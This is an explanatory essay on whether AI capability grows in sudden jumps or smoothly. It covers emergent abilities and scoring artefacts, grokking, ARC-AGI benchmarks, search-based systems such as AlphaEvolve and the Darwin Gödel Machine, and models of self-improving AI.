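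Wei and colleagues had few explanations for these jumps. They pointed out that nobody could have predicted the jumps by extrapolating from smaller models, and that any task current models fail completely might be possible for a larger one.

### All-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the suddenness came from how answers were scored. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

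| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 74% |

Prediction error falls steadily across these three rows. A model that gives the correct token a probability $p$ has an error of $-\ln p$, which is 0.36, 0.11 and 0.03 in turn. Each error is about 0.29 times the one before, as we would expect if each model were larger than the last by the same factor. Whole-answer accuracy is $e^{-10 \times \text{error}}$, so it stays near zero while the error is large and then climbs quickly.

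Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. They kept the models' answers and changed only the marking, so that an answer with one wrong digit lost less credit than an answer with four. The sudden rise became gradual. They also gave the models many more questions, and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the task did better than chance. A short test can easily miss this, since a model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

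The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, although the predicted curves still looked much like the real ones. A harder problem is that jumps also occur on tests where the answer is a single choice, so small errors can't compound across tokens. Wei and colleagues had already called all-or-nothing marking an incomplete explanation for this reason. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored multiple-choice answers by the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance still improved only after prediction error fell below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

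The dispute matters less for growth in capability than for understanding. Someone who needs all ten tokens to be right, as in a password or a line of code, gets almost nothing from a model that succeeds 3% of the time and a good deal from one that succeeds 74% of the time. This jump in usefulness is real even if nothing sudden happened inside the model, and it could abruptly speed up AI research if that research depends on long chains of steps that must all work. But it isn't evidence that the model has acquired a meaning or a rule, and anyone who had measured the model's accuracy on single steps could have predicted it.

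### A rule that forms before the scores rise

Grokking is better evidence, because in one case researchers found the rule inside the network and traced when it formed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so $100 + 20 = 7$. They repeatedly showed the network the answers to 30% of the $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible questions and tested it on the rest.

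The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test questions, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. Its test accuracy then hardly changed for thousands of passes through the training data, but rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network was doing. It converts each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds the angles. To score a candidate answer $c$ to the question $a + b$, it calculates

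$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. With $k = 1$, the number next to the correct answer would score 0.998, which is too close to be useful. The network therefore adds together the scores for five different values of $k$. All five waves peak at the correct answer and partly cancel each other elsewhere. If they count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

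After Nanda and colleagues identified the rule, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network by deleting the five waves from its calculations and checking how much worse it did on the training questions. Until about pass 1,400, the network was memorising answers and did not use the waves. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, deleting them worsened its training results more and more, so the network increasingly relied on the rule, although its test results stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it shed the memorised answers and its test results suddenly improved.

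The network lost its memorised answers because its training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, and the rule needs smaller weights than a long list of answers does. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that test scores took so long to improve because noise from the memorised solution swamped the rule's answers.

Beckmann and Queloz call this change a transition from rote memorization to principled understanding. If they are right, functional understanding did bring a sudden gain, but the understanding formed gradually, and much of it was in place before test scores changed. A forecaster who knew what to look for inside the network would have had thousands of passes' warning of the gain, which the scores alone did not provide.

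It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. The network had only one task and one rule to learn. It grokked only with weight decay or some similar pressure. With enough data, the delay disappeared, and training and test results improved together. Nanda and colleagues could measure the rule as it formed but had no general way to predict when the scores would jump. Two networks can also have equal scores without having learned the same thing. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two procedures that transformers use for modular addition. One, named "Clock", resembles the way people read a clock, and the other, named "Pizza", is unfamiliar to people but still works.

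### A switch from position to content

In the modular-addition network, the rule grew smoothly. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) reports an abrupt internal change in a system simple enough to analyse mathematically.

Transformers use a calculation called attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others. Cui and colleagues call attention "positional" if it depends on where the tokens are in the sentence, and "semantic" if it depends on which tokens they are. A network that always connects a word with the one before it uses positional attention, while one that connects "she" with a woman's name, wherever the name occurs, uses semantic attention. They use "semantic" only in this sense, and the "words" in their model are lists of random numbers, with only two in each sentence.

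Cui and colleagues studied a single attention layer learning to imitate a target that mixed both kinds of attention. The result depends on the ratio $\alpha = n/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the length of the list of numbers representing each word. Below a critical value $\alpha_c$, the solution that best fits the training data is positional and captures nothing of the semantic part of the target. Above $\alpha_c$, the best solution is semantic. The switch is perfectly sharp only when $n$ and $d$ are infinite, but experiments with $d = 1{,}000$ agreed well with the theory. A more positional target raises $\alpha_c$ because its semantic part is harder to detect.

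The switch improves performance on new examples. In one setting, below $\alpha_c$, the layer did worse than a simpler layer that could use only the positions of words. It overtook the simpler layer only once it had enough data to use the words' content.

Cui and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause this jump, but its cause is gradual. As the data grow, the semantic solution slowly catches up with the positional one, until at $\alpha_c$ they fit the training data equally well. A small amount of extra data then makes the semantic solution fit better, so the best method changes suddenly.

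The mathematics describes which solution is best, not which one training will find. Cui and colleagues had to start training close to a solution to be sure of reaching it. From random starting points, the layer could reach either solution or get stuck somewhere else. A real language model learns many patterns, and if each has its own threshold, thousands of sharp switches could add up to smooth progress. Cui and colleagues' model shows that a layer can start to use the content of its tokens at a threshold, but not that machines acquire meaning at one. Every working language model already uses the content of its tokens.

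### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, deny that a jump in scores is a sign of emergence. In physics and biology, they argue, a property is emergent if it permits a simpler description that leaves out the underlying details. Engineers can describe a moving fluid by its mass and pressure without tracking any molecules, and this doesn't require anything to happen suddenly. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, but this sudden gain isn't emergence.

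On this view, test scores alone cannot show that a language model has an emergent ability. Researchers would have to find a compact internal description that the model uses. Krakauer and colleagues consider Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board a possible example, but they cite later work suggesting that it may be closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person and contains efficient methods for many kinds of calculation, but it cannot find similarities between those methods or adapt them into a new one. Mathematicians are often poor at arithmetic, yet they can extend one idea to many problems. The inverse-square law, for example, describes gravity and, by analogy, electrical forces and sound. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence"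 for this ability to do "more with less". They think language models do more with more, and expect them to surpass people at many tasks as calculators did.

Krakauer and colleagues cite an experiment with monkeys and people as evidence that understanding has effects of its own. Both can learn by trial and error to pair arbitrary symbols according to a hidden context, and both then show a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. A person who is told the rule can form this pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model.

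A language model can also start a new task as soon as it reads an instruction, which looks much the same from outside. Its internal activity may or may not reorganise in a comparable way, but that matters only if it affects what the model can later learn. The complaint that models are inefficient is stronger, but it concerns the resources they use. A company with enough chips and data could keep increasing capability rapidly for a long time by using more of both. The distinction between capability and intelligence would affect the speed of growth mainly in new subjects, where a system that reasons by analogy would need far fewer examples.

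### The Winograd schemas

Some researchers tried to design tests that a machine could pass only by understanding. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a well-known one in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972. Each question asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase but leaves the grammar the same. Levesque wanted questions that a program could not answer by counting which words tend to occur together, so that it would have to know something about objects and containers.

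The best program in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge answered 58% of the questions correctly, little better than guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar questions scored about 90%. In a review titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues accepted that language models had beaten the test, but not that machines had acquired common sense.

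The test relied on the claim that no shortcut would work, but researchers had found questions in which word associations alone favoured the correct answer. A gain of more than 30 points in three years was therefore weak evidence that language models had come to understand, though saying so could look like changing the standard after the fact. The gain was quite good evidence that the models were about to become much more useful, which they did.

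### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that success at any fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, but one needs 50 rounds and the other needs 5 million. The two are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

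He published the definition with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The rules involve basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and the puzzles contain no language. The winning program in a 2020 contest scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score in their competition rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, partly because entrants let networks continue training on the examples in each puzzle.

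The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that years of training on more text hardly improved large language models' scores on these puzzles. Scores rose only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. Because that jump came from a change of method, it gives some support to the view that a missing ingredient can hold back progress until someone supplies it.

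The foundation then released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes on average, up from 30 seconds. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a version of o3 that scored 53% on the original puzzles scored 3% on these, and the foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. If o3's gain on the original puzzles reflected a general ability to find rules, that ability did not measurably extend to the new ones.

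Models later made progress on ARC-AGI-2 too, but the foundation suspects that they no longer had to work out much for themselves. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the foundation's number code for colours, in which 3 is green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI. The puzzles were evidently well represented in its training data. Models had accumulated shortcuts through automated practice, which Chollet had designed the test to prevent.

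### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of $64 \times 64$ coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. If a skilled but typical human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the system scores

$$S = \left[\min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

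for that level. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. Every game in the test had been finished by at least two of the ten people who tried it. The best AI system at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

Squaring makes this a harsh measure, like all-or-nothing marking, so some of the later rise could be an effect of the scoring. But squaring cannot explain a score as low as 0.50%. The foundation stops a system once it has taken five times the human number of actions, so even the slowest permitted success earns about 4%. Opus 4.6 can therefore have finished levels worth at most about an eighth of the total, which means it was failing to work out the games, not just playing them slowly.

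By September the best score was 62.7%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for OpenAI's new model, Astra, on the standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to a model and the model's moves back. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the same harness. With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
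|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. On the standard one, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so Astra doesn't have to work out the same things again. The trained model is identical in both columns, so better memory alone raised the score by about 37 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, mixing results from the two harnesses. The right figure for measuring growth since March is 62.7%.

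Astra's play is also the best recent evidence that performance can jump when a system grasps a rule. Astra recorded how each game worked in its own compact notation, then used these notes to track objects and plan its moves. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out how a game operated, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

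But this switch happens within a single game, so it is little evidence of whether capability will jump from one year to the next. Astra may also have trained on many similar games. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

The score doesn't cover everything in Chollet's definition either. It counts the actions a system takes in a game, but not the experience the system brings from training, which for Astra is far more than any person's. It also leaves out computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize considers Astra a step change but does not claim it has reached general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals, which the real world often lacks.

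### Jumps on one test and steady growth overall

While individual tests were going from near zero to near full marks, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many of them, rose at a fairly steady rate. These two facts are compatible. Suppose that a model of ability $\theta$ scores

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4(\theta - b)}}$$

on a test of difficulty $b$, and that three tests have difficulties of 145, 155 and 165. The table shows the scores as ability rises by ten points at a time.

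| Ability | Test A ($b = 145$) | Test B ($b = 155$) | Test C ($b = 165$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 33% |
| 160 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 67% |
| 170 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 96% |

The score on each test jumps by 76 points in a single step, but the jumps come at different steps, so the average rises by about 30 points per step. Someone who saw only Test B would report that a new ability had suddenly appeared at 160. At Epoch's estimated rate of 15 points a year, each step would take eight months.

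The way researchers build tests makes such leaps more common. A test that current models already pass is of little use, so designers look for tasks that people find easy and models fail. Every version of ARC-AGI began with AI scores near the bottom of the scale, so any large change had to be a rise. Journalists and investors pay attention while scores are changing and lose interest once they reach the top. We should therefore expect to see a series of dramatic jumps even if the underlying ability grows smoothly.

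But an index that averages many tests can look steady even when one ability improves suddenly. If one test out of 40 went from 0% to 100%, the average would rise by only 2.5 points, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences between models. Whether such a jump affects takeoff depends on the ability. Suddenly getting good at unfamiliar grid games would change little by itself, but a model that became able to tell which experiments are worth running could change the pace of AI research.

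## Improvement by trial and selection, and what understanding adds

A researcher who can't tell which experiments are worth running can still make progress by running many of them and keeping whatever works. Natural selection improves organisms this way, and training a neural network is similar. Neither process involves understanding intelligence, but according to the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, such understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice". How fast AI can improve depends on how much that understanding helps.

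### Generate, test and keep

Improvement by trial and selection means repeatedly producing a candidate, testing it, and keeping it if it beats what came before. Nobody has to know why a candidate works. If each trial takes time $\tau$ and a share $q$ of trials succeed, the average wait for the next improvement is $\tau/q$. For example, if one trial in a thousand succeeds, the wait averages about 17 hours when a trial takes a minute and about 19 years when it takes a week.

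The loop therefore needs trials that use few resources, enough good candidates, and a reliable test. Suppose that 1% of candidates are real improvements, and that the test passes all of these but also passes 5% of the rest by mistake. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 good ones and 495 useless ones get through, so about five in six of the changes the team keeps are useless. Running the loop faster doesn't change that proportion.

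Natural selection makes up for mostly useless mutations by testing a vast number of organisms at once, but each generation still has to grow up. Gradient descent is much faster because it doesn't have to guess. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then changes all the weights together:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In a network with $n$ weights, a small random step of the same length typically changes the error by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much, and half the time it makes the error larger. With a billion weights, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about one part in 32,000.

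Gradient descent needs no knowledge of the subject the network is learning, but it needs an error that changes smoothly with the weights. Researchers choosing between two network designs, or deciding which experiment to run next, usually have no gradient to follow, so they have to think of candidates and try them.

### Where good candidates come from

In the 1970s, Lenat's program AM looked for new ideas in mathematics. It started with about 100 simple concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. Each concept was a short program in the language LISP, and AM made new concepts through small changes to these programs, such as combining two of them. Many of the results were worthwhile mathematical ideas. But AM could not find good rules of thumb for the new areas it reached, and it stalled.

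Lenat then tried to discover new rules of thumb in the same way. He reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that small changes to useful rules almost always produced rules that were useless or worse. He concluded that AM had succeeded because LISP was closely related to mathematics, so a slightly altered program for one mathematical idea was likely to express another. LISP had no such relationship to rules of thumb.

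For his next program, Eurisko, Lenat designed a language that split each rule into dozens of labelled parts, so that a rule usually still made sense after a small change. Eurisko's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, and Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles. For example, it lowered its rating of energy guns because a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to them. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Rule changes then eliminated most of the fleet's unusual features, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

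Traveller suited trial and selection because simulated battles were easy to run and had clear results, and because human players had missed some good designs. Improving Eurisko itself was harder. Lenat let the program rewrite its own control code, but he reported that its changes always caused bugs. Testing a new rule of thumb also took about ten times as much effort as testing a new concept, because Eurisko might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the rule was any good. This problem applies to self-improvement in general, because a method of discovery can be judged only by the discoveries it leads to.

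By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum instead blamed both programs' lack of general knowledge, comparing them to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. Eurisko had run for several thousand hours of computer time, and they did not think running it longer would have fixed the problem. This problem is separate from the one Lenat described in 1983, because a better language for rules would not have supplied the missing facts. Both problems leave the search with too few good candidates. The evidence for both comes from Lenat's own accounts of his programs, and he also chose their starting concepts, so it is hard to tell how much of the programs' success was due to him.

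Language models supply better candidates because they have learned much about code and mathematics from text. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines such models with selection. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the results. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database, shows it to a language model with other attempts and their scores, and asks for a change. It then runs the new program, scores it and stores the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the model's changes to mutations and the evaluator to natural selection's test of fitness.

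AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two $4 \times 4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The saving grows for larger matrices, because the same method can be applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. Two $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrices require five levels of blocks, so the new method takes $48^5$ multiplications, about 10% fewer than the $49^5$ that Strassen's takes. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

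The matrix problem also shows why the test must be reliable. Computers round off numbers, so a slightly wrong method can look right. The evaluator therefore rounded each number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the method was exact.

A language model writes every change that AlphaEvolve tries, and the rest of the system runs, scores and stores the resulting programs. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out what each contributed. Results on the matrix problem got worse when they used only a single small model, and also when the model had to start from the original program every time, so selection contributed too. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Part of that difference probably comes from AlphaEvolve's other advantages, such as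 more information in its prompts and the ability to change a whole file.

AlphaEvolve is therefore poor evidence that blind trial and selection are enough. But gradient descent produced the knowledge in its language models, starting from random weights. So a process without understanding can build functional understanding, which makes later searches faster. Even if growth needs understanding, that understanding may develop along the way.

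People also did much of the choosing. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested the problems behind most of the new mathematical results and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The loop itself is not hard to copy, since the open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

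### Systems that improve their own tools

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that it uses. It found a better way to divide up a matrix calculation, which made that part of the software 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This work took days instead of the months that engineers would have needed.

This is a weak kind of self-improvement. If a 23% speed-up in one calculation saved only 1% of training time overall, that calculation took up only about 5% of the total, and making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% saving every month, training time would take almost six years to halve. Faster growth would need larger savings, or savings that made the next ones easier to find.

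The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from the company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, modifies its own code more directly. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Sakana AI's paper *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls such proofs impractical, so the system uses tests instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. It picks an agent, has a language model rewrite that agent's software, and tests the new version on programming problems. It sometimes picks agents other than the current best, because a mediocre one may lead to a better design later.

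With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50% on a set of problems from SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another programming test. Improvements included better tools for editing files and a way for the agent to review its own work. The language model stayed the same throughout the search. It wrote every change to the software and then used that software to solve the test problems. Because the model itself did not become more capable, gains of this kind should run out once the tools no longer limit its performance.

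Several successors exist, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on the same set of SWE-bench problems. These scores do not measure progress in the method, because the systems used different language models and the original 50% came from a different set of problems.

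Some of this newer work aims to choose trials better rather than run more of them. Lai and colleagues, for example, decide which agent to modify next partly by how well its descendants have performed. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scores proposed edits before running them. If the scores are accurate, a system can skip most of the trials that would fail.

### How knowledge shrinks a search

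The chemistry program Dendral shows how much knowledge can narrow a search. Dendral had to work out how a molecule's atoms fit together from its formula and some laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum report how many structures remained possible for one molecule, $\mathrm{C_{20}H_{43}N}$, as Dendral used more kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge added at each step | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
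| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

First principles removed only 16% of the structures left at that point, while the rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data removed more than a million and left one. The measurement itself also helped by providing new information about the molecule, but Dendral could not have used that information without the rules. The most helpful knowledge was therefore practical and narrow. A system might not need deep principles to search well, at least on problems that experts already know how to solve.

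Enough computing power could have replaced this knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that 43 million processors would speed up a blind search by the same factor. But they thought knowledge has a greater advantage when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves at each turn and has time to look six moves ahead, which means examining about 730 million sequences. A computer 900 times as fast can look two moves further. If the program instead uses knowledge to narrow each turn to the five most promising moves, the original computer can look twelve moves ahead.

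### A model of skilled and blind search

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model of what skill at choosing is worth. In discussions of AI research, people often call this skill research taste. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share $q$ are productive. With probability $b$ the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a trial is productive is then

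$$\pi(b) = b + (1 - b)\,q.$$

If each trial takes the same time, a researcher's speed of progress is proportional to their chance of success per trial. With $q = 0.01$, a researcher with $b = 0.1$ succeeds in 10.9% of trials and one with $b = 0.9$ in 90.1%, so the second is about 8.3 times as fast. Blind search, with $b = 0$, succeeds in 1% of trials, so the researcher with $b = 0.9$ is about 90 times as fast as blind search.

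| Productive share of hypotheses ($q$) | Speed-up from $b = 0.1$ to $b = 0.9$ | Speed-up from $b = 0$ to $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 9.0 | 9,000 |

When half of all ideas work, skill at choosing them hardly matters. As good ideas become rarer, the more skilled researcher's advantage over blind search grows without limit, but the advantage over the less skilled researcher never exceeds $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Luuk concludes that superior intelligence can speed up discovery by at most the ratio of the two skill levels, no matter how hard the problem is.

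This conclusion depends on $b$ staying the same as the problem gets harder. A chemist with $b = 0.1$ would pick the right structure on about one attempt in ten, whether there were 100 candidates or 43 million. Real researchers surely get worse at choosing when good ideas are harder to find. If the weaker researcher's $b$ falls to 0.001 on a hard problem while the stronger one's stays at 0.9, the ceiling rises from 9 to 900.

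The ceiling of 9 also depends on the model's assumption that a researcher learns after every trial whether that one choice was right. Sometimes several choices have to be right together, as when a new network design works only with a new training method and new data. If three choices must all be right before anyone sees a gain, and $q = 0.01$, the more skilled researcher's advantage is $8.3^3$, or more than 500.

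### The time that experiments take

Choosing trials well reduces the number needed but does not shorten each one. Luuk simulated this with 100 hypotheses and 900 duds, where a researcher could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test took one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. The table converts Luuk's average completion times into days and years by counting one unit as an hour.

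| Skill at choosing ($b$) | Digital tests, one hour each | Physical tests, 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 34 days | 9.2 years |
| 0.1 | 3.8 days | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 10.5 hours | 41 days |
| 1 | 9.4 hours | 38 days |

An almost blind search with fast tests finished slightly sooner than a perfect search with slow tests. Luuk also made the physical problem more complicated, so the comparison is not quite fair, but most of the gap between the columns comes from the difference in test time. In an easier simulation, where the researcher already knew 70% of the answers and there were no added duds, raising $b$ from 0.1 to 0.9 made the search only 1.8 times as fast.

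Luuk, the preprint's sole author, says that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems. Its most obvious gap is that a researcher's skill, $b$, never changes. Luuk argues that the model already contains a small version of self-improvement, since confirming one hypothesis can make others available for testing. But having more hypotheses to test is different from getting better at choosing among them. If $b$ rose during the search, progress would speed up, but within the model the acceleration would soon end, because $b$ cannot exceed 1 and a researcher at 0.9 is already close to perfect.

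The fixed test time is a more serious problem. Luuk calls it the model's "strongest structural commitment" and defends it by pointing out that a new experimental method also needs testing, but that work is done only once. If researchers spend 1,000 hours developing a method that cuts each later test from 100 hours to 10, they recover the time after about 11 tests. Luuk accepts that better instruments could shorten tests in this way and that the simulation leaves this out. Some researchers can also test many ideas together. If exactly one of 1,024 chemicals has an effect, and mixing them does no harm, testing half of the remaining chemicals at a time will find it in ten tests. Researchers need to understand experiments to do this, but they don't need to be good at guessing which chemical is the right one.

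Some delays are hard to shorten by any method. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that a million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years, only a moderate number are promising at any time, and their results determine which ones to do next. Luuk's example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. More thinking could not have replaced the machine that detected it, although better ideas might have led people to build one sooner.

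Computing is more flexible because many machines can often share one test. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each candidate. Its search for better ways to multiply matrices went through 15 successive changes to the program. If each change had needed a 100-hour test on one machine, the tests would have taken about two months. Splitting each test evenly across 100 machines would have cut the total to 15 hours.

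Testing an idea by training a full-sized model is slow, so AI researchers try most ideas on small models first. If a full-sized run takes 60 days and a small one takes a day, a team can try 60 ideas in the time one full-sized run takes. This works only if an idea that helps the small model also helps the large one. If it often doesn't, the team will keep many changes that don't help the large model. Knowing which results carry over from small models to large ones could therefore speed up AI research more than getting better at guessing which ideas will work.

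## How understanding enters models of self-improving AI

A research team makes faster progress when it knows which ideas are worth trying, but building better AI systems does not automatically improve the team's judgment. If AI systems do the research themselves, each advance may also make them better at choosing what to try next. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvement gets harder.

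### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In Bostrom's equation, which divides optimization power by recalcitrance, a self-improving system's intelligence $I$ grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence too:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r},$$

where the four constants are positive. As $I$ becomes large, the right-hand side approaches $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$, so intelligence rises by about the same amount every year. A system that is a hundred times as intelligent does a hundred times as much work on a problem that is a hundred times as hard.

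In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what return a system gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. The reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

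Yudkowsky describes three positions on self-improving AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns diminish so steeply that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. If the return is the natural logarithm of the work put in, a system that puts in 1,000 units gets back 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the return only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, which has long reinvested its discoveries and grown at a roughly steady percentage. AI raises the growth rate gradually as it takes over more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are far higher because an AI system can reinvest in a larger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do.

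Supporters of the third position also point to evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky himself calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He also notes that Fermi could calculate in advance when his reactor would become self-sustaining because he understood uranium and neutrons. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to make a similar calculation.

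### A growth model based on research effort

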